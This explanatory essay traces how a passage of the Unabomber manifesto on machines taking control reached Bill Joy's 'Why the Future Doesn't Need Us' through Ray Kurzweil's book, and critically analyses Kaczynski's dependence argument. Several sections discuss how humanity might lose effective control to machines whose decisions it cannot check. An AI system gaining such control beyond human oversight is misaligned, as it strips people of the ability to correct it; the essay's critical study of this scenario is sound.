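# How a Passage from the Unabomber Manifesto Reached Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" through Ray Kurzweil

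## Who wrote what, and when?

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that new technologies could endanger the human species. Near the start, Joy quoted several hundred words by Theodore Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber, on how people might come to depend on machines. The words come from paragraphs 172 to 174 of Kaczynski's anti-industrial tract "Industrial Society and Its Future", usually called the Unabomber manifesto. Joy had found them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected great good from the same machines. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on robots taking the place of humans, but he found that quotation elsewhere.

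### Kaczynski

Kaczynski, a mathematician, was born in Chicago in 1942. According to the History channel's *This Day In History*, he studied at the University of Michigan and became an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, but resigned abruptly in 1969. He eventually moved to a small cabin in Montana without electricity or running water.

Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski mailed or planted sixteen bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The FBI code-named the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines. The first person killed was Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento. *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1995) identifies the other two as Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive killed at his home in New Jersey in December 1994, and Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association,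 killed in April 1995. Several of the injured worked in computing, as did Kurzweil and Joy. One of these victims was David Gelernter of Yale, who was severely wounded by a package bomb in 1993. Kaczynski later wrote him a letter jeering at "techno-nerds like you".

For seventeen years the FBI did not know who the Unabomber was. In September 1995 it had at least 80 agents on the case and had taken some 20,000 calls from the public, but it had no good suspect. According to the philosopher Ole Martin Moen's *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the FBI identified Kaczynski after members of his family read the published manifesto, recognized his way of arguing and went to the authorities. Agents arrested him in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received a life sentence without parole, and died in prison in 2023.

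The killer who wrote the manifesto had not been identified when it was published in 1995, but by the time Kurzweil quoted it, he had been arrested and his name was famous.

### The manifesto and the two newspapers

The manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), is about 35,000 words long. It uses "we" throughout, although FC, short for "Freedom Club", had only one member. It calls for a revolution against the economic and technological basis of society.

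Kaczynski got it into print by threat. In April 1995 he wrote to the New York Times that he would stop killing if the Times, or a magazine such as Time or Newsweek, published a manuscript he was working on. According to Howard Kurtz (1995), in *Unabomber Manuscript is Published*, the Washington Post's front-page story on the affair, he sent out four letters and the bomb that killed Murray on the same day. In late June the typescript reached the Times, the Post and the magazine Penthouse. The terms, as Robert McFadden (1995), in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand*, set them out for readers of the Times, were these:

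- One of the two newspapers had to print the full text within three months.
- It also had to print a follow-up message in each of the next three years.
- In return the bomber would stop trying to kill people, though he kept the right to destroy property.
- If both newspapers refused, Penthouse could have the text, but he would kill one more person.

The newspapers gave the typescript to the FBI. On 2 August both printed excerpts of about 3,000 words that their editors thought newsworthy. On 13 September the two publishers, Donald Graham of the Post and Arthur Sulzberger Jr. of the Times, met Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, who recommended printing the whole typescript for public safety. The publishers agreed. "Neither paper has any journalistic reason to print this," Graham told McFadden.

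The full text appeared only in the Post, on Tuesday 19 September 1995. It ran as an eight-page supplement, separate from the news sections, in all 850,000 copies of that day's paper. The Times ran McFadden's report on its front page but did not print the manifesto. It shared in the decision to publish and paid half the cost, which the publishers put at between $30,000 and $40,000.

The newspapers divided the labor for a mechanical reason. The Post could insert a separate section into a weekday paper, but the Times could do so only on Sundays, and apparently neither publisher wanted to give the bomber a Sunday readership. Rupert Cornwell (1995), in *I'm a serial bomber, published, you know* for the London Independent, enjoyed the irony that the arrangement depended on the kind of technology the Unabomber loathed.

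Kurzweil wrote in an endnote that both newspapers had published the manifesto in September 1995, but only the Post had printed it. The mistake is easy to make. *Entire Unabomber Manifesto Published by New York Times Washington Post*, an article in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, credited both papers in its headline, although its text explained that the supplement ran only in the Post. The Times later put the full manifesto on its website under the date 26 May 1996, so a reader who found it there might suppose that the paper had printed it. Kurzweil's mistake does not affect the words he quoted, but it suggests that he had not consulted the 1995 newspapers for the history of the text.

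### Copies on the web

Most people who read the manifesto after that Tuesday probably didn't read it in the printed supplement. On the morning of 20 September, Elliott Parker e-mailed out a complete copy headed *Unabomber's Manifesto* (1995) from a Central Michigan University address. He had taken it from Pathfinder, the website of the publisher Time Warner, after a tip from a journalist at the Houston Chronicle. By the following spring, the e-mail was part of a telecommunications archive sold on CD-ROM. A month after the Post's supplement, a newspaper in Ann Arbor printed an abridgment, Agenda Publications' *Unabomber Condensed*. The abridgment's editor had downloaded the original "off the Internet" and counted 232 numbered paragraphs under 27 subheadings. Another copy, undated and with the Post's introductory note still attached, was on a server at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology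 (MIT).

These copies differ in wording. Such differences are called variants, and the manifesto had acquired some within a day. In paragraph 16 of the version on the Post's website, FC complains that the leftist wants society to "solve everyone's problems for them, satisfy everyone's needs for them". The text that Parker passed on has "solve everyone's needs for them", which makes little sense. Someone copying the text had evidently skipped from the first "everyone's" to the second and left out the words between. The same copy has "confirm" for "conform" in paragraph 26 and a shortened sentence in paragraph 11.

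It is harder to say where these errors arose. Some may have been in the supplement itself, because the Post's web version includes corrections that the paper printed on 22 September, two days after Parker's e-mail.

Kurzweil directed his readers to one of these web copies, a plain-text file at Northern Illinois University, and noted that there were many others. He did not say which copy he had used.

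### Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy

By 1998 Ray Kurzweil had spent more than two decades developing products that included a device that reads print aloud to blind people, a music synthesizer that bears his name, and software that turns speech into text. MIT named him Inventor of the Year in 1988, and he published his first book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990. In 1997 he sold his speech-recognition company to a Belgian firm. He told readers of his second book that the firm's latest product let him dictate the rest of it.

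In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast the coming century from the exponential growth of computing power. He estimated that computers would have the memory and speed of a human brain by about 2020. He argued that people could keep pace only by merging with their technology, and he expected that by 2099 there would be no clear line between humans and computers.

Hans Moravec had worked since the 1970s on robots that navigate on their own. As a student at Stanford he programmed a cart with a camera to cross a room full of obstacles, and he later built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. His first book about the long-term future of such machines, *Mind Children*, came out in 1988, and Kurzweil had cited it in his notes before Joy read either writer.

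Joy quoted Moravec's second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. In it, Moravec predicted, stage by stage, how robots would advance from simple machines to human-level intelligence by the middle of the twenty-first century. He expected that robots would eventually replace biological humans.

Bill Joy helped build the software that much of the internet ran on. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he did much of the work on the university's version of the Unix operating system and wrote vi, a text editor that programmers still use. In 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he helped design its processors and the programming language Java. He was Sun's chief scientist when the *Wired* essay appeared. By coincidence, he had gone from Michigan to Berkeley, as Kaczynski had some years earlier.

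Joy argued in the essay that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale) and robotics, which he grouped as GNR, pose a new kind of danger because small groups could misuse them and their products might copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would give up developing certain technologies and pursuing certain knowledge.

### Two terms

Kurzweil printed the passage from the manifesto under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Kurzweil describes them as Nottingham weavers who lost a modest but comfortable living to the new machinery and formed a secret society in 1812. When asked who led them, they named "General Ned Ludd", after a boy who, according to legend, had broken two machines through clumsiness. Imprisonment and hangings ended the movement.

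Kurzweil's account of the Luddites is broadly right, but his dates are imprecise. The Luddite attacks began in 1811, and he places the power loom in the early eighteenth century, although Edmund Cartwright patented it only in 1785. "Luddite" has since come to mean anyone who opposes new technology, and is usually pejorative.

A secondhand quotation is one that a writer takes from a text that quotes the original. Joy's quotation of Kaczynski is secondhand, while his quotation of Moravec is not. The text in the middle, here Kurzweil's book, is a carrier. A web copy of the manifesto may contain typing errors, but its readers can still see paragraphs 171 and 175, whereas readers of Kurzweil's book see only the paragraphs he selected, in the setting he gave them.

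Kurzweil seems to have worked from a full text of the manifesto, since he quotes another part of it a few pages later and comments on the whole. If so, Joy was the first in this chain to quote the passage secondhand.

### The chronology

Joy first read the passage before Kurzweil's book was on sale, in a partial preprint that Kurzweil gave him in the autumn of 1998. *Robot* came out at about the same time (bibliographies date it to 1998 or 1999). Joy's essay draws on both books, but the Kaczynski passage did not reach him through *Robot*.

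| Date | From the manifesto to Joy | From Moravec to Joy |
|---|---|---|
| June 1995 | Kaczynski sends the typescript to the Times, the Post and Penthouse | |
| 2 August 1995 | Both newspapers print excerpts | |
| 19 September 1995 | The Post prints the full text | |
| 20 September 1995 onward | Copies spread on the web and by e-mail | |
| Autumn 1998 | Kurzweil gives Joy a partial preprint | |
| 1998 or 1999 | | Moravec publishes *Robot* |
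| January 1999 | Viking publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | |
| April 2000 | Joy quotes Kaczynski from Kurzweil's book | Joy quotes Moravec from *Robot* |

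## What does Kaczynski's passage argue, and what did the excerpt leave out?

The passage comes from a section of the manifesto headed "The Future" (paragraphs 171 to 179). Just before this section, Kaczynski doubts that people would suffer less if industrial society survived than if it collapsed. In paragraph 171 he supposes that it does survive and that after some decades it runs smoothly. He then considers, one by one, the kinds of society it might be.

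| Paragraph | What Kaczynski supposes | What he expects | In the excerpt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | Industrial society survives and works out its faults | Several kinds of society are possible | No |
| 172 | Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people | Machines do all the work, and either they make all their own decisions or people keep control | Yes |
| 173 | The machines make the decisions | Humanity is at their mercy and cannot switch them off | Yes |
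| 174 | People keep control | A tiny elite runs the machines and kills the rest of humanity, lets it die out or keeps it like domestic animals | Yes |
| 175 | Computer scientists fail, so human work remains necessary | Less able workers lose their place, and the system engineers the others to be docile | No |
| 176 | Several of these possibilities mix | Machines do the important work and people do trivial jobs for each other | No |
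| 177 | The system survives another 40 to 100 years | People depend more than ever on large organizations, and little wild nature remains | No |
| 178 | Technology goes on changing the human environment | People adapt, probably because someone re-engineers them | No |
| 179 | | It would be better to discard the whole system | No |

Kaczynski argues that people will lose their freedom whether artificial intelligence succeeds or fails, so only the end of industrial society could protect that freedom. This argument works only if every case ends badly, because if one were tolerable, people could keep industrial society and aim for that outcome.

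The excerpt contains only the case in which the computer scientists succeed. It opens with "First let us postulate", but omits the alternative in paragraph 175, which begins "But suppose now that the computer scientists do not succeed". Someone who reads only paragraphs 172 to 174 might reasonably conclude that people should stop short of building intelligent machines.

In paragraph 175, Kaczynski expects that even if artificial intelligence is never developed, ordinary machines will take over the simpler tasks and leave a growing surplus of workers who cannot acquire the training the system demands. He says this is already happening. Those who still have jobs must become more skilled, more reliable and more obedient, and each works on a tiny specialized task. Such a society might still encourage fierce competition for power and prestige, he adds, but very few people could reach the top.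 Paragraph 176 describes a milder future in which people earn their living by shining each other's shoes, driving each other around in taxis and waiting on each other's tables. Kaczynski finds this contemptible and doubts that many people would find such work fulfilling.

The excerpt also omits Kaczynski's reservations. In paragraph 177 he concedes that these scenarios do not exhaust the possibilities. He claims only that they are the most likely kinds of outcome and that he can think of no plausible alternative that is more palatable. This weakens his argument by cases considerably, because someone else might think of a better alternative.

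Kaczynski postulates intelligent machines rather than forecasting them, and his most confident forecast does not mention them. He calls it "overwhelmingly probable" that within 40 to 100 years (between 2035 and 2095, counting from publication) people will depend more than ever on large organizations and will owe many of their physical and mental qualities to engineering.

In the single sentence of paragraph 179, Kaczynski recommends that people "dump the whole stinking system", and in the next paragraph he turns to strategy for a revolution. In the manifesto, the passage is therefore part of the case for that revolution, but in the excerpt it looks like a standalone forecast about computers.

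Errors in printed copies of the manifesto have also removed text. In the Anarchist Library's copy of *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski complains that all the earlier editions he knew of had errors. Some had lost whole sentences, and he thought a few errors changed or obscured the meaning of an entire paragraph. The Post's corrected web version, at least, has no visible gap in paragraphs 172 to 174.

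### The dependence argument

Kaczynski begins paragraph 173 with an admission. If machines make all their own decisions, nobody can guess what they will do, and he can say only that humanity would be at their mercy. He then considers an objection: surely people would never be foolish enough to give machines all the power? His reply is the dependence argument, which has five steps:

1. Society and its problems become more complex, while machines become more intelligent.
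2. Machines come to make better decisions than people do.
3. People therefore leave more and more decisions to machines.
4. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
5. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, so the machines are in effective control.

Kaczynski argues that humanity "might easily" drift into dependence on machines, which is a weaker claim than saying that it must. He says explicitly that he is not predicting that people will deliberately surrender power or that machines will seize it. His argument doesn't require the machines to have ambition or ill will, or the people to be especially foolish, because people have a good reason for handing over each decision.

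The manifesto contains other, similar arguments. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen's critical study, recounts Kaczynski's example of the car, which was very useful at first. Cities then developed in ways that made life difficult for pedestrians, so more people bought cars. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), a book he wrote in prison, Kaczynski argued that groups that restrain their use of a technology tend to lose out to groups that do not. This would strengthen paragraph 173. If he is right, people might keep delegating decisions even after they had noticed the danger, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind.

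The argument's first two steps are fairly safe, because Kaczynski has already supposed in paragraph 172 that machines do all things better than people. But "better results" is vague. A company that lets a machine set its prices can soon see whether profits have risen. It takes much longer to find out whether a machine has chosen a good school system or foreign policy, and people disagree about what a good one would be. Delegation would probably go furthest where results are easy to measure.

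People also have reasons to keep some decisions even if a machine would decide better. They may want to choose their own work, spouse or government. Kaczynski ought to take this objection seriously, since he believes most people need to direct their own efforts. He could answer that most people never made the decisions that keep large systems running. In paragraph 65 he says most workers are employees who spend their days doing what they are told. If their managers took orders from machines, these workers would lose very little control.

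In step 4, the claim about competence, Kaczynski says that the decisions needed to run society will become too hard for people, not that people will forget how to make them through lack of practice. Training can preserve a skill, but it cannot help with a decision that no human could ever have made well.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from dependence to control. A city depends on its waterworks, and shutting them down for a month would be disastrous, but the waterworks do not control the city, because its citizens can repair them, replace the managers or lay new pipes. People can be unable to live without a thing and still control it, as long as they can change what it does. Instead of obeying all the machines or switching them all off, people might overrule a single decision, replace one machine with another, or gradually build a simpler system that they understand.

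Dependence also existed before modern life. Moen observes that Kaczynski worries about people's dependence on power plants that might fail, but not about their ancestors' dependence on rain that might not come.

I think Kaczynski has a reply.

 

Unlike rain and waterworks, the machines in Kaczynski's passage make decisions. People can sensibly overrule a machine only if they can tell when it has decided badly, and a decision too complex for them to make may also be too complex for them to check. The argument therefore depends on whether people can judge decisions they could not have made themselves.

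People can often judge work they could not do themselves. A patient who could never perform an operation can get a second opinion beforehand and can tell afterward whether it relieved the pain. Judging is harder when the results take decades to appear, or when every second opinion comes from a similar machine. Kaczynski does not discuss this in paragraph 173. He describes how people could lose control, but does not show that it would happen easily.

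### Machines or an elite?

In paragraph 172, Kaczynski offers two cases. Either machines make all their own decisions without human oversight, or people keep control over them. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, people might leave most decisions to machines but keep a veto over the most serious ones.

Perhaps Kaczynski would count any such arrangement as human control. His two cases would then cover everything, but elected governments, courts and rival owners might share that control. In paragraph 174 he assumes it would belong to "a tiny elite", and the only support he gives there is that an elite already controls large systems today. Readers who think voters have some say over those systems will not accept this.

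The two cases are also hard to keep apart, because the dependence argument describes how human control could turn into machine control. Kaczynski gives no reason why the elite of paragraph 174 would escape this. If the argument is sound, the elite would also find that machines made better decisions and would eventually not dare to switch them off, so it might not rule for long.

Kaczynski expects two differences from the present while the elite rules. Better techniques will give the elite more control over the masses, and the elite will no longer need their work. The second is probably more important, because workers can bargain only while somebody needs their work.

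He then imagines three kinds of elite. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everybody, giving each person a healthy upbringing and a wholesome hobby, and giving "treatment" to anyone who became discontented.

Kaczynski argues that an elite's good intentions would not save the masses. *The Communications of Ted Kaczynski as part of his Terror Bombing Campaign* (Slade, 2022) reprints a communiqué in which he similarly claims that even a completely unselfish elite would have to manipulate people to keep the system running. In paragraph 174, however, the system runs without human work, and the kind elite manipulates people because the people have nothing to do.

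### The power process

Kaczynski writes that life under the kind elite would be so purposeless that someone would have to engineer people "to remove their need for the power process" or to make them satisfy it with a harmless hobby. His explanation of why having nothing to do would be so bad depends on the term "power process," which he had explained about 140 paragraphs earlier, but the excerpt doesn't include that explanation.

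According to paragraph 33, people have a need, probably biological, to pursue goals that take effort and to reach at least some of them. The manifesto calls this the power process, and its three main elements are goal, effort and attainment. Most people also need a fourth, autonomy, which means directing the effort themselves. Half a dozen people who agree on a goal and achieve it together can all satisfy the need, but people who work under rigid orders cannot.

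Kaczynski illustrates this with a man who can have anything just by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first but eventually becomes bored and demoralized, and may end up clinically depressed. Kaczynski thinks something similar happened to leisured aristocracies, which had power but no need to exert themselves.

Some aristocrats avoided boredom by setting themselves artificial goals. The Japanese emperor Hirohito, for instance, became a distinguished marine biologist. Kaczynski calls such pursuits surrogate activities. His test is whether a person would feel seriously deprived without the pursuit if he had to spend most of his time and energy meeting his biological needs, in ways that used his body and mind in a varied and interesting manner. If he would not, the pursuit is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski says Hirohito would hardly have missed studying the anatomy of sea creatures,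 but most people would miss love and sex. He believes that many people, perhaps most, find surrogate activities less satisfying than real goals.

These earlier paragraphs explain Kaczynski's objection to the society run by a kind elite. The machines put everybody in the position of the man whose wishes come true, and the wholesome hobbies are surrogate activities. Without them, a reader who sees "power process" and "drive for power" in the same sentence may think Kaczynski means a desire to dominate others. He says in paragraph 33 that the power process is closely related to the need for power but not quite the same. The pioneer farmer in paragraph 57, who chooses a piece of land and makes a farm of it, goes through the power process without ruling anyone.

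The idea also connects the possible futures. In paragraph 174 people redirect their drive for power into hobbies, in paragraph 175 they redirect it into specialized tasks, and in paragraph 176 they do trivial jobs that leave them unfulfilled. Kaczynski objects to all three for much the same reason, but the excerpt includes only the hobbies.

Kaczynski's evidence for the theory is thin and consists largely of historical anecdotes. In one of them, about Hirohito, a surrogate activity apparently worked. Kaczynski also treats scientists' habit of going straight from one problem to the next as a sign of dissatisfaction, but they may do so because they enjoy solving problems.

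Even if the theory is true, engineering could remove the need. Kaczynski accepts that the engineered people might be happy, but his final objection is that they would not be free. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), a study of Kaczynski's ideology based on his private papers, explains that freedom in the manifesto means the ability to live according to natural human instincts. Someone who cares mainly about happiness could accept the facts as Kaczynski describes them and still prefer the engineered society.

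Moen's main criticism is that Kaczynski relies on values of this kind without stating or defending them. Kaczynski treats the harms of technology as very serious but assumes that people can accept natural harms, such as disease, stoically. He needs this view or a similar one to get from his forecasts to paragraph 179, because the collapse of industrial society would bring back many of the old harms. A reader who gives those harms full weight may prefer even a rather bleak future with machines.

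### Where Kaczynski found his ideas

Early commentators had to guess at Kaczynski's sources from the manifesto. In 2000 the University of Michigan opened a collection of his papers, which includes copies of journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from his cabin. Fleming used these papers and a second collection at Pennsylvania Western University to establish what Kaczynski had read.

He concludes that Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. The power process and surrogate activities come from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization", Kaczynski's word for training people so thoroughly in moral rules that they feel guilty and powerless, appears to come from the French biologist René Dubos. Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, a wiki article that summarizes an earlier study by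 Fleming, lists three of the books: Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954), Morris's *The Human Zoo* (1969) and Seligman's *Helplessness* (1975).

Fleming does not identify a source for the machine scenarios in paragraphs 172 to 174. Ellul is an obvious candidate for part of the dependence argument. He held that modern societies adopt the most efficient method in every field until people have little real choice left, and Kaczynski likewise expects people to delegate decisions to machines because machines get better results. But this resemblance does not show that Kaczynski took the argument from Ellul. For example, another scholar had placed Kaczynski in a tradition of German conservative critics of civilization, such as Oswald Spengler, because their views were similar, but Fleming found no evidence that Kaczynski had read Spengler or even knew of him.

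Moen compares the society ruled by the kind elite to the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and Kaczynski uses that title in paragraph 170 to mock the plans of people who love technology.

Kaczynski also wrote about computers elsewhere. Fleming quotes an undated essay in which he urged the radical environmentalists of Earth First! to devote at least half of their journal to the development of the industrial system, especially genetic engineering, computer technology and propaganda. All three subjects come up in paragraph 174, where the elite owns the machines and uses propaganda and biological techniques on everyone else. He may have drawn the scenarios from these long-standing concerns rather than from a single source.

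## Why did Kurzweil quote Kaczynski, and how did he answer him?

Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski because he thought the manifesto explained the dangers of technology as persuasively as anything else on the subject, and because he was surprised to agree with much of it. He rejected Kaczynski's remedy, a return to nature, because he thought it was too late for that and people would have to merge with their machines to keep pace with them.

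Kurzweil discusses Kaczynski at the end of "1999", the eighth chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which surveys what computers could do when the book came out. He begins the chapter by imagining all computers stopping at once. Few people would have noticed in 1960, but in 1999 the electricity would have failed, along with telephones, banks and almost every vehicle except old cars. He argues that computers already have "their figurative hands on our plug", though many people take comfort in being able to switch them off. He calls the computers of 1999 "dependable, docile, and dumb" and expects only the dependability to last.

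Kurzweil had therefore made part of the dependence argument himself before he quoted Kaczynski's version of it.

### "The New Luddite Challenge"

The section with this title begins with the passage, which is about 600 words long. Kurzweil doesn't introduce it, and he names Kaczynski only at the end. This may just be the book's layout, since Kurzweil starts many chapters and sections with quotations and puts each author's name underneath, as he does with Claude Debussy earlier in the same chapter. Those quotations are much shorter, though, so a reader can easily glance down and see who wrote them.

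Kurzweil goes straight from Kaczynski's name to the story of the Nottingham weavers. He doesn't say that the quotation comes from the Unabomber manifesto until the end of the section.

In Kurzweil's version of the legend, Ned Ludd broke the machines by accident, and people suspected of later damage would blame him. The New Republic's *Neo-Luddism's Tech Skepticism* says Ludd smashed two knitting machines in a fit of rage in 1779, but adds that he may be fictional. Kurzweil evidently knew of the doubts, because a character in a later chapter says Ludd probably never existed.

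According to *Against Technology*, a book review in Physics Today, the English professor Steven Jones also connects the Luddites with Kaczynski, tracing the movement from the weavers to the Unabomber. But the weavers were defending their living, whereas in the passage nobody needs to work and Kaczynski worries about who makes the decisions. By telling the weavers' story next, Kurzweil turns the discussion toward jobs.

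He admits that new jobs elsewhere are little comfort to people who have lost their own. The musicians' union was unhappy when advertising agencies began to use Kurzweil synthesizers instead of hiring live musicians. His company pointed out that makers of industrial films, who could never afford an orchestra, were now using original music by a musician with a synthesizer. This did not persuade the union, because synthesizer players tended not to be members.

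He nevertheless argues that automation creates more and better jobs than it eliminates, and gives these figures for the United States:

| | 1870 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 12 million | 126 million |
| Share of the civilian population with jobs | about a third | about two thirds |
| Output per person, in 1958 dollars | $530 | at least ten times as much |
| Adults with a high-school diploma | 2 percent | over 80 percent |
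| College students | 52,000 | 15 million |

Kurzweil's figures for the share of people with jobs exaggerate the change. The United States had about 39 million people in 1870 and about 270 million in 1998, so the share rose from roughly a third to just under half. The 1998 share comes close to two thirds only if it leaves out children, but Kurzweil's 1870 figure includes them.

A more serious problem is that the history of employment since 1870 is little evidence about the case Kaczynski supposes in paragraph 172, where machines do everything better than people. The machines of those years could do only some of what people do, so when a machine took over one task, people could move to another. They could not do this if machines were better at every task.

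Kurzweil compares jobs to a ladder of skill, on which automation removes the bottom rungs and adds new ones at the top. So far, people have kept climbing by getting more education. But his "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that technology improves at an ever faster rate, so he argues that the ladder will eventually extend beyond the ability of any human, however educated. He concludes that people will then keep pace only by merging with computers to gain their abilities.

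Kaczynski raises the same worry about training in paragraph 175, and in paragraph 178 he thinks someone will probably re-engineer people to fit their changed environment. So Kurzweil recommends much the same thing that Kaczynski feared, which a reader who had only the excerpt would not know.

Kurzweil concedes that some people will dislike the idea of merging with computers. He expects the issue behind Luddism to broaden in the twenty-first century from people's livelihoods to what it means to be human. But he thinks the Luddite movement will fail again because it has no "viable alternative agenda".

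Kurzweil finds Kaczynski's case about the dangers and damage of industrialization "compelling", but the proposed return to nature "neither compelling nor feasible". He says there is too little nature left and there are too many people.

Kurzweil is slightly unfair to Kaczynski when he describes him as wanting the species to give up all its technology. In paragraph 208 of the manifesto, Kaczynski distinguishes tools that a small community can use without outside help from technology that depends on large organizations, and he expects the simple tools to survive. Kurzweil's point about population is stronger, but Kaczynski had already accepted it. He says in paragraph 167 that the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology, and he wants the revolution anyway. They disagree more about whether anything could justify a collapse than about how much harm it would do.

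The dependence argument could still be sound even if Kurzweil is right about all this, because people have more reason to worry about the future if they cannot go back.

### The dialogue

Kurzweil ends the chapter by talking with an invented reader, whom he later names Molly. They discuss computer poetry and painting until she turns to "someone much less respectable". Kurzweil wrote both parts, and some of the objections he gave Molly are better than his answers.

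Molly reminds Kurzweil of what he said about all the computers stopping, and asks whether people have already drifted into the dependence Kaczynski describes. He says they are "certainly there with regard to the dependence", but that the machines are not yet intelligent enough, and he doesn't say what will happen when they are.

Molly is surprised that the quotation is so coherent. Kurzweil agrees that the manifesto is well written, and quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who called its language "clear, precise and calm". (Wilson wrote about the manifesto in the New York Times in 1998, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*.) But Molly asks why he quoted Kaczynski at all. She says that the Luddites can hardly want a murderer as their spokesman, and that Kurzweil is discrediting their movement by using him as one.

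Kurzweil accepts that this is a legitimate objection. He says he could defend the quotation as an example of violent Luddism, which he considers a strong possibility in the coming century. Molly replies that he seemed to be using it as more than an example, and he admits he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

This admission explains Kurzweil's choice of paragraphs better than the defense does. He could have illustrated violent Luddism by quoting Kaczynski's plans for a revolution. Instead, he chose three paragraphs about machines that do everything better than people, which is roughly what Kurzweil himself was forecasting.

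Molly worries that Kaczynski will damage the reputation of other Luddites, but Kurzweil's attention also helped Kaczynski's own reputation. Feral House, which published Kaczynski's collection *Technological Slavery*, listed Kurzweil and Joy in the front matter as technophiles who had "expressed their regard" for his work.

### The second extract

Kurzweil quotes paragraph 121 of the manifesto to show what he agrees with. In it, Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another, so people cannot keep the good parts and get rid of the bad. His example is medicine, where progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments need expensive equipment that only a rich industrial society can provide.

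"So far, so good," Kurzweil comments. He disagrees with Kaczynski's next judgment, that the bad parts outweigh the good, though he says even this is not a crazy position. He allows that humanity may one day regret its technological path, but he believes the potential gains are worth the risk. He admits that this belief is "not a position I can easily demonstrate".

Kurzweil lists material gains such as wealth, health and longer lives, but he cares more about the chance for people to expand their minds and create knowledge, which he calls "an essential spiritual quest". He answers "Yeah, basically" when Molly asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for it.

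He adds that society is pursuing technology for material gain. This is probably true, but it makes his position harder to defend, because most of the people who would bear the risk have never agreed to take it for a spiritual quest, and some would surely refuse.

Kurzweil's advice at the end of the dialogue is also in tension with his agreement with paragraph 121. When Molly asks what people should do, he says they shouldn't view technology as an impersonal, inexorable force. She reminds him that he has called its advance inexorable himself. He concedes the point, but says people can still shape technology and choose its direction, as he has tried to do in his own work.

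Kurzweil can hold both views if he means that people can decide which inventions come first, or pay for more of the useful ones. His reading machine for blind people was a good invention. But if technology is one system, the advances in computing that make a better reading machine possible will also help other people build more dangerous machines. Kurzweil gives no example of people steering the whole system away from a danger.

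### Terrorism and attention

Molly says she is still uncomfortable with Kaczynski as a spokesman, since he is a confessed murderer. Kurzweil replies that he is glad Kaczynski is in prison, but that terrorism is unfortunately effective. Molly disagrees because she thinks terrorism makes people dismiss the terrorist's ideas as crazy.

Kurzweil answers that the same person can conclude that evil acts must come from an evil thesis and also notice how strongly the terrorist must feel, and wonder whether a more moderate version of his views might be legitimate. Molly compares this to Hitler's "big lie". Kurzweil sees a similarity, but says that Hitler's views were as extreme as his tactics, whereas many aspects of Kaczynski's argument are reasonable.

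Kaczynski had made a similar calculation. In paragraph 96 of the manifesto, he claims that he had to kill people to get his message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression. The killings got the manifesto into the Washington Post, but Kurzweil offers no evidence about whether they persuaded anyone.

Strong feelings are also poor evidence for a thesis, because people feel strongly about false ideas too. Kurzweil had a better reason to take the manifesto seriously. He had read it and found parts of it convincing.

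### Merger as an answer to the dependence argument

The figures on jobs do not rebut the dependence argument, because everyone could have a well-paid job in a society where machines made all the important decisions. Merging with machines is a more promising answer, but Kurzweil presents it as a way for people to keep up with the demand for skill and never applies it to paragraph 173.

If people's abilities grew as fast as the machines', the decisions needed to run society might never become too complex for people. They could keep making those decisions, or at least check the machines' decisions and overrule the bad ones.

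For this to work, people would have to become more capable before they handed over control. In Kurzweil's own forecasts, they hand over a great deal first. His later chapters describe life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and they match the dependence argument quite closely:

| Step in the dependence argument | Kurzweil's forecast |
|---|---|
| Machines make better decisions than people | In 2029 it is difficult to name a human ability that machines lack |
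| People leave more decisions to machines | In 2019 people make few decisions without consulting machines |
| The decisions become too complex for people | In 2029 machine magistrates make most of the decisions in a court, because the issues are too complicated |
| People cannot switch the machines off | In 2029 people realize that their civilization cannot end its dependence on machine intelligence |

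The magistrates are officially agents of a human judge. Kurzweil likewise predicts that in 2019 the law will require a human to take responsibility for each decision, even if a machine initiated it. These rules keep people formally in charge, but Kaczynski's argument is about who is in effective control.

The people of 2029 already have brain implants, but the implants do not make them as capable as the machines. Molly, who has them, spends three years studying for a seat at the meetings of a census commission, and complains that she cannot download the material as her machine companion George does. She has merged with George only in the chapter on 2099. If Kurzweil's dates were right, people would depend for decades on machines more capable than themselves, and merger could not protect them during that time.

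An implant is also a machine, and its owner may depend on it as much as on any other. In 2029, Molly says that the implants heavily influence "so-called human decisions". A person who used an implant to check a machine's decision would be relying on one machine to check another. That might be safe if she controlled the implant and could tell when it was wrong, but Kurzweil doesn't explain how she would do either.

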